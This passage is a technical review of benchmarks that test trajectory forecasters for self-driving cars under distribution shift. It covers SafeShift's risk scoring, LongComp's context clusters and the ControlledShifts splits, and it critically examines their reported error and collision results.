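The individual features include speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), difference from the speed limit, waiting time where paths cross, and the share of time the agent follows a lane. Another feature measures how far a track lies from the nearest cluster of typical tracks, so unusual movements count as well as fast ones.

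The social features come mostly from traffic-safety research. Time headway is how many seconds one vehicle follows behind another, and time-to-collision is how long two agents have before they meet if neither changes speed. A further feature compares the times at which two agents would reach the point where their paths cross. There are also checks for overlapping positions and for unusual pairs of tracks. The braking needed to avoid a crash is

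required deceleration = Δv² / 2d

where Δv is the closing speed and d the gap.

Stoler and colleagues invert features such as time-to-collision so that a higher number always means more risk. They take the worst moment of each feature and add the results with weights from an earlier framework:

individual score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ · maxₜ vᵢ(t)

social score(i, j) = Σᵥ wᵥ · maxₜ vᵢⱼ(t)

score(i) = individual score(i) + Σⱼ social score(i, j)

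Here v runs over the features, vᵢ(t) is the value for agent i at time t, and vᵢⱼ(t) is the value for agents i and j together. The score for the whole scene is a weighted sum over its agents, with more weight on those near an agent the forecaster must predict. Dividing by the number of agents keeps scenes from scoring high merely because they are crowded, but it also reduces the effect of a single near miss on a busy street.

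These formulas would miss a driver who saw trouble early and dealt with it calmly. Stoler and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened if the driver had simply carried on, as a distracted person might. Their program finds the lane sequence an agent was following and extends its motion along that lane at constant speed. It then scores the extended path against the paths that everyone else really took. Only one agent at a time is inattentive. The final score for each agent is the larger of the two:

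final score(i) = max(score with all recorded paths, score with i carrying on)

In an invented example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary car 45 metres ahead. The driver brakes steadily and stops 5 metres short. The required deceleration is highest at the start, at 15² / 90 = 2.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. In the version where the driver carries on without braking, the required deceleration reaches 22.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 5 metres, far more than tyres can deliver, and the cars collide. The final score therefore marks the scene as risky, even though the recording looks uneventful.

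### MTR's collision rate doubles while its distance error stays the same

Stoler and colleagues scored about 170,000 Waymo scenarios, held out the highest-scoring 20% and divided the rest at random into training and validation sets. For comparison, they also split the scenarios at random and with Ye and colleagues' clustering method. They tested MTR, which led the Waymo leaderboard at the time, and A-VRNN, a weaker recurrent model. The table gives results for MTR, with the seen set first in each pair.

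| Held-out scenarios | minFDE | Collision rate of MTR | Collision rate of recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.58 → 1.59 m | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Clusters | 1.50 → 1.55 m | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| Top 20% by risk | 1.59 → 1.59 m | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.005 → 0.017 |

The collision rate here is the average number of other agents that a predicted path hits, so 0.100 means one collision for every ten predicted paths. MTR would appear to handle the risky scenes as well as the ordinary ones if minFDE were the only measure. A-VRNN's collision rate also more than doubled, from 0.042 to 0.099.

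The collision rate in the recorded traffic also more than tripled, to 0.017 on the unseen set. Real crashes are far too rare to produce that rate. People walking close together and small errors in the recorded positions are more plausible causes. Whatever the cause, the higher rate shows that agents in the held-out scenes were nearer to one another. Subtracting the recorded rate from MTR's leaves 0.039 on the seen set and 0.083 on the unseen set, which is still a doubling. But MTR's rate was 8.8 times the recorded rate on the seen set and only 5.9 times on the unseen set. Neither calculation is clearly the right correction.

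Since minFDE did not change, MTR's forecasts may have been no less accurate in the risky scenes, and much of the rise may have come from vehicles being closer together. A predicted path that runs 1.5 metres too far to one side is harmless if the next car is 3 metres away but produces a collision if it is 1 metre away. The result is still a problem for a planner, because it needs the most accurate forecasts where space is tight, and MTR's were no more accurate there.

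Part of the rise also comes from how the split works. The score picks out agents that would have hit someone had they carried on, and a forecaster that predicts six paths will often include one in which they carry on. That path counts as a collision even if its probability is low and the driver really might have been distracted. Removing the risky scenes also made the seen set safer than normal traffic, which lowers the baseline collision rate. Compared with the random split's 0.061, the rate of 0.100 is 64% higher, rather than 127%.

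The what-if step made a modest difference. MTR's collision rate rose by 115% from the seen to the unseen set when Stoler and colleagues ranked scenarios by the recorded paths alone, and by 127% when they used the full score. They reasonably took the larger increase as confirmation that the what-if score captures more kinds of risk. But a score built from near-collisions should raise the collision rate, so the increase is not independent evidence that the held-out scenes were more dangerous to drive in.

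No model was both trained and tested on the risky scenes, so it is unknown whether such training would have improved MTR's result or whether 0.100 is about the best this design can achieve in tight traffic.

### Fewer predicted collisions, at a price

Stoler and colleagues then tried to lower the collision rate with three changes to training. They gave agents with high risk scores more weight in the loss. They also gave the network a version of the score as an input, computed from the extended paths so that it didn't depend on future data. Finally, they added a loss term that rewards the model for assigning the highest probability to the predicted path that collides least with the recorded traffic.

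| Version of MTR | Collision rate, seen | Collision rate, unseen | minFDE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.044 | 0.100 | 1.59 m |
| With Frenet+ | 0.043 | 0.099 | 1.59 m |
| With risk scores only | 0.046 | 0.103 | 1.61 m |
| With collision loss only | 0.038 | 0.093 | 1.92 m |
| With scores and collision loss | 0.037 | 0.086 | 1.91 m |

For MTR, the full remedy reduced predicted collisions in the unseen scenes by 14%, but it raised minFDE by 20% and lowered mean average precision from 0.30 to 0.22. Nearly all of this loss in accuracy appeared when the collision term was added, probably because MTR is already trained to give the highest probability to the path closest to the recording, which conflicts with avoiding collisions. A-VRNN, which is not trained this way, had only a 6% drop in its collision rate, but its minFDE improved from 5.55 to 4.94 metres.

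The training lowered the collision rate by 16% on the seen scenes and by slightly less on the unseen ones. The unseen rate was 2.3 times the seen rate both before and after, so the training did not make the model any less affected by the move to riskier traffic, although Stoler and colleagues present it as a remedy for that shift. The model does predict fewer collisions on both sets of scenes, which may be useful.

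Frenet+ made almost no difference to MTR under this shift in risk and raised A-VRNN's collision rate by 4%, although it had removed most of the effect of a shift in road shape in Ye and colleagues' test. Stoler and colleagues suspect that lane coordinates do not suit pedestrians and cyclists, who often move outside lanes, and point out that vehicles can stay in their lanes and still collide at a junction. They also added lane coordinates to the models' usual ones instead of replacing them, so their test differs from Ye and colleagues'.

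### New combinations and new situations in LongComp

A single risk score can be high because of a fast driver, a narrow gap or a crowd of cyclists, so a rise in error on high-risk scenarios does not show which of these made forecasting harder. The *LongComp* preprint of November 2025 separates what the target agent is doing from what the agents around it are doing. Stoler and colleagues borrowed the idea from image labelling, where a model might train on pictures of red cars and green apples and then have to recognise a green car.

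The ego context covers the target agent's motion, lane, speed limit and distance from stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed bumps. The social context covers how crowded the scene is and, for each direction from which another agent might approach, how the nearest one is moving. All these features come from the history, so the grouping depends only on what a forecaster could know, whereas SafeShift used the recorded future in its score.

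The ego context list has 346 numbers and the social context list has 1,443. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses each list to 16 numbers from which the original can be approximately restored. K-means clustering then groups the compressed lists into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

To build a test set, the program finds the contexts with the highest average Kalman difficulty. In the open-world setting, it holds out every agent in those contexts. In the closed-world setting, it returns half of the combinations to the training data, which then includes every context but not every combination. The following invented grid has four contexts of each kind, with turning and crossing traffic as the most difficult.

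| | Empty road | Car ahead | Oncoming car | Crossing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed | training | training | training | open only |
| Slowing down | training | training | training | open only |
| Changing lane | training | training | training | open and closed |
| Turning | open only | open only | open and closed | open and closed |

"Open only" marks combinations that the open-world test holds out but the closed-world test leaves in training. In the closed-world test, the forecaster has trained on turns with an empty road and on crossing traffic at steady speed, and must handle a turn through crossing traffic. In the open-world test, it has never trained on a turn or on crossing traffic. The real clusters have no names. The closed-world test also draws on more contexts than the grid shows, because the program keeps holding out contexts until the test set is large enough.

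Stoler and colleagues used a small MTR model with 2.5 million parameters and about 500,000 target agents from the Waymo data. The errors are much larger than SafeShift's when averaged across Feng and colleagues' difficulty classes.

| Plain MTR | minADE | minFDE | Brier-FDE | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world, seen → unseen | 2.11 → 2.11 | 4.63 → 4.99 | 5.12 → 5.47 | 5.0% |
| Open world, seen → unseen | 1.97 → 2.12 | 4.33 → 5.15 | 4.82 → 5.65 | 14.7% |

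Both tests added similar Kalman difficulty, so the larger rise in error in the open world probably comes from the missing contexts. The closed-world result is fairly encouraging, because a forecaster trained on turning and crossing traffic separately seems to handle much of their combination, and its average error along the path did not grow. The headline figures weight the end point heavily, because minFDE and Brier-FDE are nearly the same measure and together make up two thirds of the average.

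The split assigns agents individually, so two cars from the same scenario can end up with one in the training set and the other in the unseen set. The forecaster may then be tested on a junction and moment it trained on from another car's position. In both settings, this could make the unseen set a little easier than new traffic.

### What LongComp's added modules improved

Two additions to MTR are meant to narrow the gaps. The first places three layers of twelve small networks between the encoder and the decoder. A gating network sets the weight of each small network from the compressed ego and social contexts. The hope is that the model can handle a new combination of familiar contexts by reusing what it learned about each one. The second addition is an extra output trained to predict the scene's Kalman error at two, four and six seconds, which pushes the network to represent how difficult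 the situation is. Together, the additions add fewer than 100,000 parameters.

Stoler and colleagues report that the two additions together shrank the gap from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed world and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open world. The 2.8% and 11.5% figures compare the improved model's error on unseen contexts with plain MTR's error on seen ones. But the improved model also did better on seen contexts, by 4.0% and 1.2%. Compared with its own error on seen contexts, its error on unseen ones is about 7% higher in the closed world and 13% higher in the open world.

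By that measure, the gap narrowed slightly in the open world and widened in the closed one. In the closed world, the modules reduced minFDE for new combinations from 4.99 to 4.84 metres, but they improved the forecasts for familiar combinations more. The lower error is a reason to choose a forecaster with the modules, but the closed-world results do not support the claim that the modules help a model generalise to new combinations.

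Testing the two additions separately also does not establish how they work. In the closed world, predicting difficulty accounted for most of the gain. In the open world, predicting difficulty alone slightly worsened the unseen minFDE, from 5.15 metres to 5.17. The small networks alone lowered it only to 5.13 metres, and the two additions together lowered it to 5.01. Differences this small may depend on the random start of training, and the paper gives only one result for each version.

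### What the choice of features and cut-offs decides

All these tests use real traffic, but people choose which of its properties define the shift, and that choice can change the result a lot. When SafeShift tested the forecaster MTR on different splits of the same recordings, holding out clusters lowered its predicted collision rate by 15%, while holding out the scenarios with the highest risk scores raised it by 127%. Neither figure measures MTR's robustness to unfamiliar traffic in general.

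Scenes unlike those in training can still be easy. When Navarro and colleagues held out the most distinct clusters of road layouts for their 2026 benchmark, the unseen roads were mostly long, straight and simpler than those in training. Clustering algorithms group scenes by similarity, without measuring how difficult they would be for a driver.

Clustering can also suggest natural kinds of traffic that may not exist. LongComp's contexts had silhouette scores between 0.31 and 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. These scores indicate real structure without sharp boundaries, so some held-out situations probably closely resemble situations in the training data. A different number of clusters would also have moved the boundaries.

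The cut-off raises a similar problem because risk scores form a continuous distribution with a long tail, and a scenario just below the top 20% hardly differs from one just above it. A stricter cut-off would make the test set more unusual but smaller, and would leave more moderately risky scenes in training that the forecaster could learn from. No cut-off can add events that the cars never recorded, so this kind of split mostly tests the change from ordinary to tense traffic rather than from tense traffic to a crash.

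Researchers have not agreed on rules even for simpler splits. *STEP* describes three ways of randomly dividing the same drone recordings of roads: rotating the test portion through the whole dataset, taking a share from every location, or making a single cut. Other researchers hold out a whole location for testing. *STEP* provides ready-made splits by location and by how critical the scenarios are, so two forecasters can at least be tested on the same split.

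### A common toolkit for scoring scenarios

SafeShift's program worked only with Waymo's format. The preprint *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan et al., 2026) rebuilt it as an open-source toolkit for any driving dataset. The first layer, an adapter, converts recordings to a common format and is the only part a user has to write for a new dataset. The second computes features, combines them into scores and runs the what-if test. The third draws the scenes and plots the score distributions. Users can swap features, weights and what-if behaviours through configuration files, which makes these hand-made choices easy to see and vary.

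The toolkit keeps most of SafeShift's features, adds Kalman difficulty and trajectory shape, and gives extra weight to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Its revised what-if test lets one agent at a time continue at constant velocity, scores only pairs that include the ego vehicle, and keeps the change that raises the risk score most. SafeShift extended paths along the lane, but this test does not follow the lane, so on a bend it may send a car into oncoming traffic's lane and count a risk that an inattentive driver would not have created. The EgoSafeShift benchmark uses a similarly adapted SafeShift score, computed from the ego vehicle's point of view.

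In a trial on 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets, the most critical change was an inattentive ego vehicle in 34.4% of Waymo scenarios, 28.3% of Argoverse 2 scenarios and 19.7% of scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners. In each dataset, an inattentive other agent was the most critical change in 36% to 40% of scenarios. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the differences for the ego vehicle come from traffic density, since Waymo scenes contain the most vehicles. The scenarios also differ in length, lasting 9.1 seconds in Waymo, 11 in Argoverse 2 and 6 in nuPlan. An inattentive car has less time to hit something in a shorter scenario, which could explain some of nuPlan's low figure.

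The trial also showed that the difference between an agent's speed and the speed limit means different things for different agents. For cars, it reflects how someone is driving. Pedestrians and cyclists move slowly at a nearly constant speed, so for them it mostly reflects the road's limit. If this feature had the same weight for every agent, a person walking beside a fast road would be classed as behaving unusually.

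Navarro and colleagues recalibrate the thresholds and weights to each dataset's distribution. This works for splitting a single dataset, where only the ranking matters, but it makes scores harder to compare between datasets because the same score can reflect different levels of danger. The toolkit does not yet have features for purely environmental aspects of a scene or for noisy and hidden observations, so it cannot split data by either.

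## ControlledShifts: one method for three kinds of shift

Studies that re-split recordings usually test one kind of shift, each with its own data, models and scores, so their results cannot show whether a forecaster handles unfamiliar roads better than risky traffic. ControlledShifts, an August 2026 preprint by Navarro and colleagues, uses one general procedure to split the same Waymo recordings in three ways and tests the same forecasters on every split.

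The procedure needs two functions. A characterisation function c turns each scenario s into a number, or a list of numbers, that describes one property of it. A splitting function f looks at those values across the whole dataset and decides which scenarios to hold back:

(seen set, unseen set) = f({c(s) for every scenario s})

The function c determines the kind of shift, and f determines how extreme it is. The three benchmarks define these functions as follows.

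| Benchmark | What c describes | What f holds out |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | number of background agents | scenarios with the most of them |
| EgoSafeShift | risk to the ego vehicle | scenarios with the highest scores |
| Environments | layout of the road network | the most distinct clusters of layouts |

SafeShift and the road clusters of Ye and colleagues would fit the same scheme. Navarro and colleagues suggest location and the mix of agent types as further choices for c.

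### How much the three test sets overlap

Navarro and colleagues also made a random split, called Uniform, and measured how much the test sets overlap. They divided the number of scenarios that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Uniform overlaps with each of the others by 8%. Environments overlaps with the other two benchmarks by 9%, and BackgroundAgents overlaps with EgoSafeShift by only 1%. The researchers conclude that each benchmark tests a distinct set of conditions.

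Most of these figures are what chance would produce. If two random test sets each hold 15% of the data, the expected overlap is

0.15² / (0.15 + 0.15 − 0.15²) = 8%

So unusual road layouts are about as common in risky or crowded scenes as anywhere else. The 1% overlap between the risky and crowded test sets means that, for sets of this size, only about 2% of the scenarios in one also appear in the other, far below the 15% expected by chance. Scenes with many background agents therefore almost never count as risky.

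SafeShift's division by the number of agents could explain this, and Navarro and colleagues keep that step in the *ScenarioCharacterization* toolkit. If EgoSafeShift does the same, it mostly tests risk in emptier scenes and could miss a forecaster that does badly when a street is both crowded and dangerous.

### BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift

BackgroundAgents uses the human labels from CausalAgents. Most scenarios in the dataset have 0 to 50 agents that matter to the ego vehicle, while the number of background agents ranges up to about 500. The benchmark holds out the scenarios with the most background agents and masks those agents, so the forecaster receives no data about them. The number of relevant agents has a similar distribution in the seen and unseen sets.

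A street beside a large car park might have 300 parked cars and eight road users that affect the ego vehicle. In the test, the forecaster receives only the map, the ego vehicle's past track and those eight road users. It learned from less crowded streets with all their background agents included.

EgoSafeShift ranks scenarios with a version of the SafeShift score centered on the ego vehicle. A near miss adds little to the score unless it involves the ego vehicle, which suits a benchmark whose forecasters predict that vehicle's path. Scores run from zero to over 100, with most scenarios near the bottom. The training and validation sets contain mostly low-scoring scenarios, and the test set contains the high-scoring ones.

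### Comparing road layouts by how heat would spread

For Environments, c must represent a road network's layout in a form that a program can compare. Navarro and colleagues turn each map into a graph, a set of points joined by links, and summarise it with a method called NetLSD. The method calculates how heat would spread along the links if every point started out hot. Heat evens out quickly across a dense network of junctions but cannot pass between unconnected roads.

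The calculation starts from the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which points have links between them:

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

Here A has a 1 for every linked pair of points and a 0 elsewhere, D lists the number of links at each point, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues λⱼ of L describe how fast different patterns of heat fade. NetLSD combines them into the heat trace

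h(t) = Σⱼ exp(−t λⱼ)

for many values of the time t. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* (2020) gives the default as 256 values between 0.01 and 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The difference between two maps is then the distance between their two lists of heat traces. As *NetLSD* (2018) explains, the result does not depend on the order in which the points are numbered, and it reflects more of the overall structure as t grows.

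Two invented maps, each with four points, show the effect. In the first, the points form two separate roads with a single link each. In the second, four links join the points in a ring, like the streets around a city block.

| | h(0.1) | h(1) | h(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate roads | 3.64 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| Ring | 3.63 | 1.87 | 1.00 |

At short times, the maps look nearly the same because heat has hardly moved. At long times, h(t) approaches the number of separate pieces, which is two for the roads and one for the ring.

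Navarro and colleagues grouped the maps into ten clusters by their heat traces and held out the clusters with the highest silhouette scores, a measure of separation that LongComp also reported. A cluster scores high if its members are similar to one another and far from the other clusters. This selection therefore favours clusters with little variety, and they expected the unseen roads to be less varied than the seen ones as well as different from them. Their examples fit this expectation. The seen maps have multi-lane junctions and wide avenues with many connections, while the unseen maps have long parallel roads with few connections, where the ego vehicle mostly drives straight.

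Those roads are unusual only in that their graphs differ from the rest of the dataset, and a city planner would probably find them ordinary. The heat trace also depends on which points are linked, not on where they lie, so a straight lane and a hairpin bend with the same connections get the same description unless the links carry extra information about shape. This benchmark therefore cannot replace tests such as scene attack.

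### What happened to the forecasters' errors

The experiments used about 45,000 scenarios and four earlier forecasters: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a smaller version of MTR. Navarro and colleagues added a reference model called Naive, a two-layer network with 624,000 parameters. It receives only the ego vehicle's past track, with no map or neighbours. All five models predict six paths.

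The table shows averages over the five models, with the seen set first. Each percentage is the average of the five models' individual percentage changes, so Naive's large errors do not dominate it.

| | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | 4.82 → 5.69 m (+21%) | 2.20 → 2.63 m (+24%) | 0.473 → 0.591 (+26%) | 0.052 → 0.037 (−22%) |
| EgoSafeShift | 4.57 → 4.93 m (+11%) | 2.00 → 2.28 m (+14%) | 0.477 → 0.488 (+2%) | 0.049 → 0.060 (+26%) |
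| Environments | 4.08 → 4.42 m (+13%) | 1.75 → 1.95 m (+13%) | 0.484 → 0.525 (+9%) | 0.049 → 0.046 (−5%) |

On the random split, the losses averaged less than 1%, so the larger changes come from how the benchmarks select and edit scenarios. Distance errors rose on all three benchmarks, but collision rates rose only on EgoSafeShift, which favours scenarios with tight traffic.

On BackgroundAgents, minFDE rose 21% to 27% for the four main forecasters. Wayformer went from 2.43 to 2.94 metres and MTR from 3.24 to 3.93 metres. The models differed more on the other two benchmarks.

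| minFDE | EgoSafeShift | Change | Environments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.96 → 11.29 m | +0.33 m (+3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 m | −0.37 m (−5%) |
| AutoBot | 2.76 → 3.35 m | +0.59 m (+21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 m | +0.93 m (+37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 → 4.14 m | +0.31 m (+8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 m | +0.68 m (+17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.11 → 2.36 m | +0.24 m (+11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 m | +0.22 m (+8%) |
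| MTR | 3.19 → 3.52 m | +0.34 m (+11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 m | +0.25 m (+8%) |

The EgoSafeShift results differ from those of the original SafeShift test, where Stoler and colleagues found that MTR's minFDE did not change but its collision rate more than doubled. In EgoSafeShift, MTR's minFDE rose by 11% and its collision rate by 28%. The two studies test "risky traffic" quite differently, with different risk scores, target agents and definitions of a collision, so the smaller rise in collision rate does not show that MTR has become better at avoiding other cars.

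### The quality and stability scores

Five error measures on three benchmarks make a long table for each forecaster. Navarro and colleagues condense it into two scores, quality and stability. One formula reproduces the published quality figures to within rounding:

score = (1/5) Σₘ √[(rₘ,seen / eₘ,seen) × (rₘ,unseen / eₘ,unseen)]

Here m runs over Brier-FDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate, e is the forecaster's result and r is a reference result. The square root averages over the seen and unseen sets, and the sum averages over the five measures. A score above 1 means the forecaster did better than the reference.

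Quality measures how much better a forecaster is than Naive, a very simple forecaster, on the same set. Stability is meant to measure how well a forecaster keeps its usual performance, so its reference is the same forecaster trained and tested on the random split.

The table works out Wayformer's quality on EgoSafeShift, with the seen and unseen values in each cell.

| | Naive | Wayformer | Averaged ratio |
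|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 11.480, 11.810 | 2.592, 2.847 | 4.29 |
| minFDE | 10.961, 11.294 | 2.113, 2.356 | 4.99 |
| minADE | 3.672, 3.965 | 0.828, 0.904 | 4.41 |
| Miss rate | 0.643, 0.687 | 0.374, 0.378 | 1.77 |
| Collision rate | 0.049, 0.053 | 0.052, 0.066 | 0.87 |

The unrounded ratios average 3.26. The three distance measures account for 84% of this score, and two of them, Brier-FDE and minFDE, are almost the same. Wayformer's predicted paths collide more often than Naive's, but this barely lowers its score, which would have been only 3.29 if the collision rates had matched. The score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a forecaster when collisions are the main concern.

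Quality is also hard to compare between benchmarks because Naive's errors vary so much. MTR's minFDE on the unseen set was nearly the same on EgoSafeShift (3.52 metres) and Environments (3.49 metres). But its quality was 2.36 on EgoSafeShift and 1.84 on Environments, largely because Naive did much worse on EgoSafeShift.

### How stability can exceed 1 when errors rise

On EgoSafeShift, all five of Wayformer's error measures are worse on the unseen set than on the seen one, and its minFDE rises from 2.113 to 2.356 metres. Its stability of 1.03 nevertheless suggests that the shift did it no harm.

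The formula allows this because it includes the seen set. Suppose Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.30 metres on both parts of the random split, an invented figure. Its contribution to stability would then be

√[(2.30 / 2.113) × (2.30 / 2.356)] = √(1.088 × 0.976) = 1.03

The forecaster does 2% worse than usual on the risky scenes and 9% better on the calm ones, so its average score is above 1. Every unseen result is worse than the matching seen result, so a score above 1 is possible only if Wayformer did better on the seen set than on the random split for at least some measures. This is probably because the split moved the riskiest scenes out of the seen set, which made that set easier.

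A developer could misread this score, because moving more of the difficult scenes out of the seen set could raise a forecaster's stability without changing its errors on those scenes. Using only the unseen set in the ratio would solve this, but the score would still combine difficulty with unfamiliarity.

Navarro and colleagues report that quality and stability rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Wayformer has the highest quality. Naive has by far the lowest, but its poor performance is the most stable. MTR and SceneTransformer don't fit this pattern. Averaged over the three benchmarks, MTR's quality of 2.24 is well above SceneTransformer's 1.76, and its stability of 0.99 is also slightly higher. AutoBot has the lowest stability, but its unseen minFDE is lower than MTR's and SceneTransformer's on both EgoSafeShift and Environments, so the least stable forecaster can still be one of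 the more accurate ones after the shift.

Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the reference is hard. A constant-velocity rule would be easier to interpret, but they consider it too weak for useful comparisons. A small trained network is a stronger reference, although its errors depend on how its training went.

### Using Naive to check whether the scenes are harder

Navarro and colleagues use Naive as a reference for the other models, but its errors can also roughly indicate difficulty. Naive receives no map or information about neighbours, so a strange road layout or a missing row of parked cars cannot directly affect its predictions. If its error rises, the ego vehicle's motion has probably become harder to predict from its past track.

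Naive's minFDE rose by 12% on BackgroundAgents and 3% on EgoSafeShift, and fell by 5% on Environments. For the other four forecasters, it rose by 21% to 27%, 8% to 21% and 8% to 37%, respectively. All four had a worse percentage change than Naive on every benchmark, which suggests that harder scenes alone do not explain their increases.

The comparison looks different in metres. On EgoSafeShift, Naive's error rose by 0.33 metres, about as much as SceneTransformer's, Wayformer's and MTR's, and only AutoBot's rose clearly more. On BackgroundAgents, Naive's error rose by 12%. The averages for the five models imply that it started at over 10 metres, so it rose by more than a metre, compared with 0.52 metres for Wayformer and 0.69 for MTR.

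Neither way of comparing is always right. If the ego vehicle drives 20% faster in the unseen scenes, every model's distance errors may grow by roughly the same percentage. If it has to brake more often for things no model could have foreseen, every model's errors may grow by roughly the same number of metres. Without knowing which happened, we cannot tell how much of the loss on BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift occurs because the unseen scenes are harder to predict.

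The Environments result is clearer because the errors moved in opposite directions. Naive, which uses only past motion, did slightly better on the unseen roads, with minFDE falling by 0.37 metres. The forecasters that also use the map and neighbours did worse, with minFDE rising by between 0.22 and 0.93 metres. This is the best evidence in the study that unfamiliar surroundings can reduce accuracy even when the driving is simple. For Wayformer and MTR, however, the error at the end of the path grew by only about a quarter of a metre.

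Naive is still a crude gauge. Its miss rate on Environments rose from 0.677 to 0.723 even though its average error fell, so a drop in very large errors may have hidden a rise in moderate ones. Naive was also trained on the seen set, so some of the change in its scores may come from unfamiliar speeds or manoeuvres. A comparison model trained on the unseen kind of scene would separate these effects better, but the study does not include one.

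### Crowding and deletion in BackgroundAgents

The unseen scenarios in BackgroundAgents come from places with far more background agents, which the benchmark then deletes. An increase in error could therefore come from the deletion or from something else about crowded places, such as slow traffic, many crossings or drivers looking for parking.

Naive never receives any neighbours as input, so deleting them cannot explain its 12% increase. The increase must come from the choice of scenarios, or from chance in a single test. At least part of the benchmark's effect is therefore unrelated to reliance on irrelevant agents.

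The earlier CausalAgents experiments estimate the deletion effect. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all background agents, without selecting crowded scenes, the minFDE of the models that forecast only the ego vehicle rose as follows.

| | Before deletion | After deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.853 m | 0.895 m | +5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.487 m | 0.516 m | +6% |
| Wayformer | 0.848 m | 0.885 m | +4% |

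These increases are much smaller than the 21% to 27% in BackgroundAgents. The remaining 15 to 23 points do not necessarily come from harder scenes, because the forecasters in the older study had much more training data and the new benchmark deletes more agents per scene. Roelofs and colleagues found that forecasts change more when a larger fraction of the agents disappears, so deletion should have a stronger effect on a very crowded street than on an average one.

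Navarro and colleagues could separate the causes with two more tests, running the forecasters on the crowded scenes with all agents left in and on ordinary scenes with the background agents deleted. If the error is high in the crowded scenes before any deletion, the places themselves are difficult or unfamiliar. If it rises only after deletion, the forecasters were relying on agents that should not matter.

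### Lower collision rates with less to hit

On BackgroundAgents, the collision rates of SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR fell by 34% to 39% while their distance errors rose. Navarro and colleagues describe the drop as a lack of collisions with the agents that remain. If collisions with the deleted agents are no longer counted, the rates could fall without any improvement in the forecasts, because a predicted path through an emptied parking lane would no longer hit anything.

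Having fewer agents to hit may not fully explain the drop in collisions. The average drop across all five models was only 22%, so the changes for Naive and AutoBot roughly cancelled each other out. If fewer agents were the only cause, both models should also have had fewer collisions, unless their larger errors sent more predicted paths into the remaining traffic.

On Environments, fewer hazards are a more convincing explanation for the drop in collision rates. Naive's paths end nearly 8 metres from the true position, so how often they collide depends largely on how many other agents are nearby. Its collision rate fell by 7%, and the other forecasters' rates fell by between 0.1% and 9%. Long roads with few junctions probably have less traffic close to the ego vehicle's path.

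The collision rate of the recorded tracks would be a more direct check, but ControlledShifts doesn't give one. When Stoler and colleagues held out clusters of roads, the recorded tracks' collision rate fell by more than either forecaster's, so the change in traffic could explain all of the forecasters' apparent improvement.

On EgoSafeShift, by contrast, Naive's collision rate rose by 8% on the unseen set, compared with 21% to 45% for the other four models. If Naive's increase roughly reflects the closer traffic, then closer traffic explains only part of the other models' increases. But a forecaster with a higher collision rate than Naive's isn't necessarily more dangerous. An accurate forecaster predicts paths in the lanes where other cars drive, so a small timing error can cause an overlap, while Naive's paths may avoid other cars because they leave the road.

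The 0.25-metre threshold makes the measure even harder to interpret. If the threshold applies to the distance between the centres of two agents, the measure counts a collision only when their paths put one car almost exactly on top of another. It would miss two cars scraping each other side by side, because their centres would be almost 2 metres apart.

### Single training runs and unusual model results

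Navarro and colleagues report one result for each model on each benchmark, with no repeated runs, so it is unclear which differences would remain if the models were retrained from another random start.

The results on the seen sets suggest that this matters. The training sets of any two benchmarks share more than two thirds of their scenarios, so a model should do about equally well on each seen set. MTR does, with a minFDE between 3.19 and 3.24 metres on all three. Wayformer's minFDE is 29% higher on Environments than on EgoSafeShift (2.72 metres against 2.11). Naive's differs in the opposite direction and is 36% higher on EgoSafeShift than on Environments (10.96 metres against 8.04).

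If the EgoSafeShift scenes were easier, MTR and Naive should have benefited too. Some of the variation may come from features of the scenes that affect only certain models, but lucky and unlucky training runs are at least as plausible. The differences are larger than the 8% and 11% that Wayformer lost on the two unseen sets. They also mean that Wayformer's stability of 1.03 could be due to an unusually good EgoSafeShift run.

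The reduced MTR has less than half of the 60.1 million parameters that Feng and colleagues list for the usual model. On EgoSafeShift and Environments, its minFDE is higher than that of AutoBot, the smallest of the four forecasters. In SafeShift, MTR reached a minFDE of 1.59 metres after training on a set more than three times as large, though for a different mix of target agents. Its middling result in ControlledShifts is therefore weak evidence of how the full model would perform with full training.

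A dataset of 45,000 scenarios may also limit how well the other large models perform. When Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on a tenth of the Waymo training data, its minADE was 1.222 metres, compared with 0.900 metres when they used all the data. A larger dataset would probably include more of the rare roads and situations, which might narrow the gap between seen and unseen sets more for some models than for others.

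AutoBot's results are also puzzling because its average errors are so high relative to its final errors. Forecast errors usually grow with time, so the average error along a path (minADE) should be well below the error at its end (minFDE). For Wayformer and MTR, minADE is between 36% and 39% of minFDE on the two benchmarks where both appear in full. On EgoSafeShift, AutoBot's minADE is higher than its minFDE, at 2.91 versus 2.76 metres on the seen part and 3.58 versus 3.35 metres on the unseen part. On Environments, its minADE is slightly lower than its minFDE but still unusually close to it.

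Such figures are possible if the predicted paths take a poor route to a fairly good end point, but they could also come from an error in how the software reads AutoBot's output or calculates the average. Either way, they lower AutoBot's quality score. If its minADE were 37% of its minFDE, about the same proportion as for the other two, its quality on EgoSafeShift would rise from 2.29 to about 2.7, well above MTR's 2.36. Its collision rate, the lowest of the five models, is also uncertain until someone explains these paths, because a collision can occur anywhere along a path.

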